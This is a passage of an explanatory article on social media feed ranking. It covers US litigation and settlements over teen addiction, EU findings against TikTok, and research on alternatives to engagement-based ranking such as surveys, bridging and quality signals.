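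This approach is practical for lawmakers because a company knows what data its ranking uses but can't easily tell which teenagers regret the time they spend on its app. Kalra's experiment in India also gives the approach some scientific support. It found that personalisation keeps people on an app for longer, though it did not show that personalisation causes compulsive use.

### Is a personalised feed speech?

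Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked a federal court to block SB 976, arguing that curating a feed is expression protected by the First Amendment. They relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court treated platforms' decisions about moderating content as protected expression. On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block the law's key parts, ruling that the companies were unlikely to win.

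According to Stanciuc, Davila accepted that moderation can be expressive, since a company that bars self-harm videos is making a value judgment. He considered personalisation different. A platform shows someone cat videos because a model predicts they will watch them, and its executives needn't have any opinion about cats. Davila called the resulting feed "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests.

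This describes the predictions fairly, but the weights less well. People at X decided that a reply should count for ten likes, and people at Facebook set the weight of the angry reaction to zero after linking it to misinformation. Those are judgments about what a feed should contain, rather than reflections of what a user does. The companies therefore have a better argument that some ranking decisions are their own speech than Davila's cat example suggests. The argument is much weaker for a formula designed only to maximise viewing time. But the more the companies present the feed as their own speech, the harder it becomes for them to blame any harm on the people who post.

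Davila was deciding only whether to suspend the law while the case continued, so his ruling doesn't settle whether it is constitutional.

### What the Los Angeles jury decided

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., who said she had used the platforms compulsively since she was six. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* lists the features she blamed, including infinite scroll, constant notifications, autoplay and algorithmic recommendations. TikTok and Snapchat's owner, Snap, settled before the trial.

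In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), jurors found that Meta was negligent in the "design or operation" of Instagram and that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. They separately found that Meta knew or should have known that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors, that it failed to warn users adequately, and that this failure was also a substantial factor in the harm. The jury reached similar conclusions about YouTube.

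The verdict form had no question about which feature was at fault. One juror could have answered yes because of autoplay and another because of the recommendations, so the verdict doesn't establish whether the ranking or the interface caused the harm.

A company can be held liable for failing to warn users even if nobody knows how to make its product safer. But Anderson and Wood's work suggests that a warning that calls the product addictive could itself make users feel less in control.

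MLex reports, citing the plaintiff's lawyers, that the jurors deliberated for nine days and split 10 to 2. California requires nine votes out of 12 in a civil case. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and made Meta responsible for 70% of each, so Meta's share is $4.2 million and YouTube's is $1.8 million. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict on 9 June. Both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

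### What the verdict says about causation

In California, a substantial factor is one that contributes more than trivially to a harm. It doesn't have to be the only cause, and the plaintiff only has to show that it was more likely than not a cause. K.G.M. said that social media had worsened her mental health struggles, so the verdict doesn't rule out other causes.

The law professor Eric Goldman, quoted in Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*, thinks the companies could attack this part of the case on appeal by arguing that K.G.M. didn't cleanly prove causation, given her earlier trauma. Judge Kuhl found the evidence sufficient, meaning that it could support the jury's answer. A judge can uphold a verdict she wouldn't have reached herself, so the ruling isn't a second, independent finding that Instagram harmed K.G.M.

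Most of the research concerns averages, which are hard to apply to one person, and the verdict concerns one person, so it is hard to generalize. Suppose that 10 in every 100 teenagers who don't use an app become depressed, compared with 15 in every 100 otherwise similar teenagers who do. The app accounts for five of those 15 cases. If a jury knew only that a depressed teenager used the app, the chance that it caused her depression would be about one in three, too low to win a lawsuit. But a jury also hears about her history, how she used the app and what happened when she stopped, and from that it could reasonably, though perhaps wrongly, conclude that she is one of the five.

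K.G.M.'s claim can therefore be true even if experiments find a small average effect. Her win doesn't show how many other users the platforms have harmed, and the other people suing will need evidence about their own cases.

### Can design be separated from content?

The companies' main defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that generally protects online companies from liability for what other people post. They argue that any harm comes from what users see, not from scrolling itself.

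Kuhl rejected this. She found substantial evidence that Meta's design features had harmed K.G.M. regardless of the content she viewed or shared, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. Kuhl also pointed out that the jury had repeatedly been told not to consider content, Sunil (2026) reports in *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*.

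The strength of this argument depends on the feature. A notification at 3 a.m. can wake a child whatever it is about. Autoplay is harder to separate from content, because few people would let a dull video run. Recommendations are the hardest, because their purpose is to choose content. A plaintiff can still argue, without claiming that any particular video hurt her, that a recommender trained to maximise viewing would have kept her scrolling through cookery or football. This reasoning fits a claim about lost sleep and compulsive use better than one about an eating disorder, where the subject of the videos matters.

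Thousands of similar federal lawsuits are before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, California. She reviewed the platforms' features and ruled that Section 230 blocked some claims but not others. Meta appealed immediately, and TikTok joined it. On 10 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dismissed the appeals in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026).

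The appeals court ruled only on whether Meta could appeal before trial. A company normally has to wait until a case ends to appeal, except against certain rulings that a later appeal couldn't put right. If Section 230 gave Meta a right never to stand trial, an appeal after the trial would come too late to protect that right. The judges held that Section 230 provides only a defence against liability, which a court can still enforce after a trial. The ruling let the lawsuits proceed, but the judges didn't decide whether Section 230 covers the design of a feed.

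### What Meta has to change

Eight days later, a trial began in Oakland in which several states accused Meta of misleading the public about the risks to young users. The trial ended on 26 August, when Meta settled with 47 states. Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026) reports that Meta denied liability and that Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement the same day.

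Meta will pay a combined $1.2 billion a year for ten years. It will pay up to $500 million more a year if other large platforms adopt similar measures, which could bring the total to about $17 billion. Gonzalez Rogers questioned how likely the extra payments were, since those platforms weren't part of the case.

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the settlement's terms. For users under 18, Meta must set a default limit of two hours a day, block use between midnight and 6 a.m., and stop notifications at night and during school hours. A parent can lift the time limit and the night block. Meta must also hide like counts from minors and appoint an independent auditor. Most of these measures concern time and the interface. For ranking, Meta must offer minors a feed that isn't personalised, but the personalised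 one can remain the default.

New Mexico wasn't part of the settlement. In March a jury there imposed $375 million in penalties after finding that Meta had knowingly damaged young users' mental health and hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on Facebook and Instagram. On 6 August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta was a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms the community at large, and ordered it to pay another $567 million. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that he likened the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to pollution.

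Biedscheid also ordered warnings and a limit of 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, for users under 18. The measures last five years, according to Sinkewicz (2026) in *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*. They apply only in New Mexico and had no deadline to start. Meta said it would challenge the ruling, so the measures could change on appeal.

The second Los Angeles test trial ended during jury selection, after Meta settled with one plaintiff on 30 October and Snap settled with two on 2 November (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* and *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). A settlement can change a product or compensate someone, but it does not produce a court finding about what caused the harm. The next federal test trial is due in February 2027.

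### The European case against viewing time

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to users' well-being. The European Commission can therefore act against a company for handling a risk badly, without proving that a feed made a particular person ill.

The European Commission issued two sets of preliminary findings on these matters against TikTok in 2026. The February findings on addictive design covered the interface as well as the recommendations. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Commission said an endless supply of new videos could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

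In its findings of 6 November on the For You feed itself, the Commission accused TikTok of failing to assess and limit the risk that its recommendations would draw users into "rabbit holes" about sadness, self-harm or body image. Officials described this as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

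The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' stated preferences, make its controls easier to reach and stop relying on viewing time, as Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. Removing viewing time from TikTok's leaked 2021 formula would mean deleting the term for expected playing time. TikTok would then no longer show people more distressing videos just because they couldn't look away from one. But likes and comments would count for more, and Facebook's experience suggests that relying on comments also causes problems.

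The audit by Pecher and colleagues found that how much TikTok repeats the kind of content a user engages with depends heavily on the topic. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, was therefore too sweeping when she said that TikTok serves "more of the same" every time a user scrolls or likes a video. TikTok could use such results in its defence, but it would also have to show that it had properly assessed the subjects the Commission named.

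TikTok says the November findings are "fundamentally inaccurate". The findings aren't final, and TikTok can respond before the Commission decides. A fine could reach 6% of annual worldwide turnover. That would be about $11 billion if the Commission based it on the $186 billion in revenue that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, reportedly hoped to make in 2025.

A Commission decision against TikTok would bind only TikTok. Dittmer (2026) argues in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* for binding rules on design, because many leading platforms share the features at issue. The Commission has also been investigating Meta since May 2024 over whether Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour in children.

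### An option or a default?

The Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to offer, for each recommender, at least one version that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. Unlike the American measures, this requirement covers adults too.

| Measure | Who it covers | Feed without personalisation |
|---|---|---|
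| California's SB 976 | Minors | Default, unless a parent consents |
| New York's SAFE for Kids Act | Minors | Default, unless a parent consents |
| Meta's settlement with 47 states | Minors on Facebook and Instagram | Available as an option |
| Digital Services Act | Users of very large platforms in the EU | Available as an option |

The difference between an option and a default could matter a great deal, because people often leave settings as they find them. X lets its users choose a chronological feed, yet 76% of the people Gauthier and colleagues recruited were using the ranked one. Some of them probably preferred it, and others may never have thought about it. An option lets people keep the feed they prefer but does little for those who never think about the setting. A default helps them, but in California and New York it also means that a teenager who prefers the ranked feed needs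 a parent's consent.

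## What happens when feeds are ranked for something else

Recent laws and settlements mostly offer people a feed without personalisation. A platform can also keep personalisation and change what its ranking favours. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a report by academics and industry veterans, argues that the choice between today's default feeds and chronological ones is a false one.

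Companies have tested many alternatives but published few of the results. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024; later journal version, 2025) summarises public and leaked evidence, along with what experts agreed on at the workshop that Milli and colleagues cited. The participants agreed that ranking by predicted engagement brings people back. Users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed from 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. But the participants thought platforms could keep more users by adding other signals.

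### Predicting what people would say in a survey

A platform can show a one-question survey after a small random sample of posts, then train a model to predict how any user would answer about any post. The prediction becomes another term in the ranking score:

score = Σ wₐ × Pₐ + v × P(good answer)

Here v is the weight of the survey prediction. In the earlier example with Facebook's 2018 points, a holiday photo scored 0.50 and a quarrelsome post 1.15. Suppose the user has a 70% chance of calling the photo worth their time and a 30% chance of saying the same about the quarrelsome post. The photo then ranks first if 0.50 + 0.7v is more than 1.15 + 0.3v, so v must be above about 1.6. This is far below the 30 points for a comment because the user is much more likely to call a post worth their time than to comment on it.

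Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys. Predictions of people's answers can be poor. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 with the real answers, so its model explained about 4% of the variation in them. People also rarely choose anything below four on a five-point scale, so YouTube tried a scale that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

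In 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that surveys improve retention. Meta has since published some in *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), which describes a survey that asks viewers of short videos, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Viewers agreed with 48% of the matches picked by Meta's older rules for guessing interests and 63% of those picked by the model based on the survey. The model also found 66% of the videos that viewers considered a match, compared with 45% for the older rules.

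Meta now gives a modest boost to videos the model predicts are a good match and demotes those it predicts are a poor one. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Retention also improved, though Meta doesn't say by how much. Better ratings are unsurprising because Meta trained the model to predict them, so the gains in engagement and retention are stronger evidence that the survey answers contained useful information.

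A video can match someone's interests without being good for them. A person recovering from an eating disorder might truthfully say that a dieting video matches their interests "a great deal". In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, another team at Meta, moved closer to measuring behaviour by asking people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. The answers predicted next-day returns better than likes did, and better than answers about whether a video was worth people's time. Retention and engagement rose in a 14-day test.

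This question asks people to predict their behaviour, not to judge it. The nurse who misses her bus because of TikTok could answer "very likely" and wish it weren't true. A survey can therefore bring back the problem it was meant to solve. To learn whether people endorse their own use, a platform has to ask them directly, and the answers may predict retention less well.

### Rating the post itself

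A post's quality rating is the same for every viewer. Paid raters can supply it, as they do for Google's search results, or a model can estimate it from examples labelled by people. YouTube predicts whether a video is sensationalist, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice". Facebook has used a measure called click gap, which compares a website's popularity on Facebook with the traffic it gets elsewhere. The platform raises a post's ranking score for high quality or lowers it for low quality.

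Many workshop participants had found that posts with higher predicted engagement tended to be lower in quality, especially posts about politics or health. Outsiders can't reliably check this by looking at a feed. If a post gets into the feed by being either very engaging or very good, most dull posts that appear will be good ones. Dullness and quality will then seem to go together even if they are unrelated among all posts.

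Quality ratings can fail because somebody has to define quality. A model that detects spam will provoke few complaints, but one that rates news as "authoritative" may favour established outlets over a local reporter who is right. Posters can also learn to imitate whatever the model scores as quality.

### Posts that both sides value

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree with each other. A platform first has to divide users into groups, either by politics or by their past reactions to posts. It then looks for approval from each group instead of total approval.

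One simple way to compute a bridging score is to take the lower of two groups' ratings. If Democrats rate a post 5 out of 5 and Republicans rate it 2, its average is 3.5 but its bridging score is 2. A post that both groups rate 3 has a lower average but a bridging score of 3, so it ranks higher. X's Community Notes, in which users write corrections to posts, uses a similar idea to choose which notes to show. In 2020, Facebook found that comments popular with a politically mixed audience tended to be much better than comments popular with one side.

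Bridging favors posts that people on both sides rate highly, whether or not they are accurate. A correct report about a candidate's crimes might get a 5 from one party's supporters and a 1 from the other's, and rank below a video of a rescued dog. A minority's complaint could also rank low because most people don't share that minority's experience. Bridging is probably better suited to choosing among several posts about the same event than to deciding which events people hear about.

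### Return visits and user controls

Platforms can also rank for retention. Kuaishou's RLUR directly adjusts its weights to shorten the gaps between visits. More often, engineers look for actions that predict that a user will stay. Participants at the workshop said that deliberate or effortful actions, such as bookmarking a post or writing a long comment, tend to be worth more than a quick like. Finding the best weights is hard because each combination needs a large, long experiment, and ordinary records don't separate the effect of a post from the habits of the people who saw it.

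Pinterest engineers trained a ranking model to favour images that people would return to. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited images rose by 0.95% to 1.42%, according to *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025). Returning to a saved recipe is a better sign of value than reopening an app by reflex. But this measure suits Pinterest, where people save things to use later, better than it suits a feed of jokes.

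User controls, such as a button for seeing fewer posts on a subject, let people correct the ranking themselves, but few people use them. Jonathan Stray, who helped organise the workshop, said 1% or 2% of users do, in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*. Defaults have a much larger effect. An internal Meta document from 2021 reported that 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

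People use a control more when it appears on every post. One platform raised use as much as tenfold by making a control easier to find. Facebook has long had a small X for dismissing a post, and Tubefilter's *Meta’s TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (October 2025) reported on a "Not Interested" button for its short videos. Even rare clicks can help everyone if a model learns from them. When Facebook used dismissals to predict which posts people would dislike, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%. But people also use such buttons against opponents, for instance by mass-reporting their posts, so some platforms limit how much each person's reports count.

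### Five new rankings on three platforms

Companies mostly test feed rankings on outcomes that matter to them. For the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues held a competition for rankings that might reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans. They picked three winners and added two rankings of their own. A browser extension applied these rankings to the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of randomly chosen participants from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included a US presidential election. The main sample had 9,386 people, including a comparison group with ordinary feeds.

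Two of the rankings reordered posts and comments by their wording. Both moved up items that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and one also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage. "Challenging stereotypes" replaced the most political fifth of the feed, often with surprising posts, such as one in which a conservative takes a liberal position. "Diverse approval" replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both parties would value, using the lower-score method described above. "Add news" inserted articles from 95 reliable outlets with a range of political leanings.

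The table compares each ranking with ordinary feeds. The first two columns of results are in standard deviations and the rest are in minutes a day. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Affective polarisation | Positive experiences | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive wording up | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Constructive up, toxic down | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
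| Challenging stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add news | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Published overall result | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

Overall, affective polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between ratings of the two parties, which averaged about 40 degrees, fell by 1.5 degrees. Taken alone, that fall is just short of statistical significance, with a plausible range from a 3-degree fall to almost no change. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. Well-being, support for political violence and knowledge of the news didn't change measurably, even among people whose feeds contained extra news.

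The fall in positive experiences was slightly larger than the fall in polarisation, and came mainly from "add news" and "challenging stereotypes", perhaps because news is often depressing and people dislike having their assumptions contradicted. Both rankings also brought in posts from accounts the user hadn't chosen. Moving constructive posts up and toxic ones down did best of the five, since it reduced polarisation without a significant loss of positive experiences, but the experiment was too small to show that it works better than the others.

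The results provide less evidence about bridging-based ranking than the team's use of the word "bridging" suggests. The team calls both wording-based rankings "bridging", but neither measures who approves of a post. "Diverse approval" comes closest to doing so, and it had the smallest estimated effect on polarisation. But it relied on a language model's predictions of what each party would like, which the researchers didn't systematically check against real people.

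### What the sample can and can't show

The extension worked only in a desktop browser, and participants had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a computer. Their phones still showed the ordinary feeds, and changing those too might have had a larger effect. The time figures are also incomplete, because the extension would have recorded a fall in use if somebody closed Facebook on a laptop and opened it on a phone.

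About 17,000 people installed the extension, but little more than half kept it for a week, and only 3,739 answered the final survey. The new rankings can't have driven away those who left in the first week, because everyone's feed stayed the same for at least the first two weeks. After that, people with altered feeds were no less likely to answer surveys than the comparison group, which makes it less likely that dropout biased the comparison. But the results come from people willing to keep a research tool on their computer during an election, and may not apply to others.

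X may also account for much of the fall in polarisation. Among people who hadn't used X before the rankings changed, the estimated effect was 0.015 standard deviations and no longer significant. That group was smaller, so the experiment could have missed a real effect.

Stray and colleagues planned in advance to combine the results for all five rankings, which stopped them from reporting only the successes. But their overall figures for time spent match those for the two wording-based rankings alone to within a thousandth of a minute on all three platforms, and the counts of likes, shares and other actions match too. This could be a mistake, or the statistical method may have given the other three rankings almost no influence. A simple average of the five results would be about −0.29 minutes on Facebook, +0.13 on X and −0.12 on Reddit, which would make the increase on X less than half the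 published one.

### "Without sacrificing engagement"?

The paper's title describes less polarisation "without sacrificing engagement". Participants averaged about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit in the desktop browser. By the published overall figures, their time fell by about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit and rose by about 11% on X. Stafford points out in *Another algorithm is possible* that engagement fell on two of the three platforms. Meta doesn't own X, so extra time there doesn't offset its losses on Facebook, and an average across platforms is of little use to any one company.

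The title fits X under four of the five rankings. The paper's more careful claim, that better feeds need not always conflict with engagement, is fair. Stray writes in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that the team doesn't know why the platforms differ. Stafford speculates that X had become so infuriating that the new feeds were a relief. The "diverse approval" ranking doesn't fit that explanation well, because it cut time on X by half a minute a day.

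Stray expects larger effects if a platform adopts such a ranking for everyone, which is plausible but untested. Some of the team are now building tools that will let Bluesky users choose such feeds.

### Rankings and accurate beliefs

A feed could also favour posts that leave people better informed. Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2026) tested this on a miniature social network in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, first voted on 72 short arguments about six topics. Another 1,000 people gave their views on those topics before and after reading three posts.

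The researchers chose the three posts in one of five ways: at random, by total engagement, by approval from the reader's own political side, by approval from both sides, or by how much the posts were likely to improve the group's accuracy. They call the last method intelligence-based ranking. Posts approved by the reader's own side produced the most polarised and least accurate beliefs, yet readers rated those posts as more insightful. A platform that surveyed readers about whether posts were insightful might therefore have promoted the feed that misled them.

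Bridging brought liberals and conservatives closer together on some topics, and intelligence-based ranking made some factual judgments more accurate. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) describes the support for both as partial, with effects that varied by topic. Reading three posts in one sitting is also very different from using a real feed. The version that resembled a personalised feed counted only approval from the reader's own side, so it left out the angry replies that may affect ranking on X.

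Intelligence-based ranking would be hard to use on a live platform. Researchers can choose questions with known answers, but a platform often has to rank posts about a breaking story before anyone knows what happened. The method might work better for settled questions, such as whether a vaccine causes a particular illness.

### When lost engagement comes back

Companies usually judge a new ranking after a short test. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities on whether such tests are misleading. Short tests usually aren't misleading. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

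Changes to quality signals are one of the main exceptions. Facebook stopped using several of these signals, including penalties for clickbait, to rank posts for a random group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

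A likely reason is that people respond to a post immediately but take longer to decide whether an app is worth opening. On social media, changes to ranking take about a month to have half of their eventual effect on the number of daily users. Suppose demoting clickbait immediately shortens each visit by 2%, while the number of visits gradually rises. The change in total time is then

(0.98 × visits compared with before) − 1

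The table uses that one-month figure and two invented outcomes.

| Eventual rise in visits | After two weeks | After three months | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | −1.2% | +0.6% | +0.9% |
| 1% | −1.7% | −1.1% | −1.0% |

Both changes look like failures after two weeks. The first recovers its losses after about seven weeks, but the second never does. A company that always stops testing at two weeks will reject both. One that assumes higher quality is always profitable eventually will wrongly expect to profit from the second.

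Showing people unfamiliar material can also have drawbacks at first and benefits later. In a long-running test, Pinterest removed fresh content from one group's feed and the same amount of randomly chosen content from another's. *PinEqualizer* (2026) reports that fresh content had initial drawbacks, but that better retention later outweighed them.

Other losses in engagement last longer. The workshop participants said that people on chronological feeds still spent less time and returned less often after months or years. Quality signals may be more likely to raise engagement in the long run because they remove posts that attract clicks but disappoint people, whereas a chronological feed also stops choosing posts based on what each person likes. A less hostile feed might or might not raise engagement. If it benefits the country but not the individual user, people have no reason to visit more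 often, and the company's loss of engagement continues for as long as it keeps the change.

Even when ranking for quality benefits a platform in the long run, its managers may not wait long enough to see the benefit. Ravi Iyer, who worked on these problems at Meta, told Hendrix that it is hard to persuade people to accept worse figures now for a benefit in two years. The Knight-Georgetown Institute proposes requiring platforms to keep some users off new designs for at least 12 months, publish the overall results and let independent auditors check them. Outsiders could then see whether a change that a company adopted for its early gains still helped a year later.
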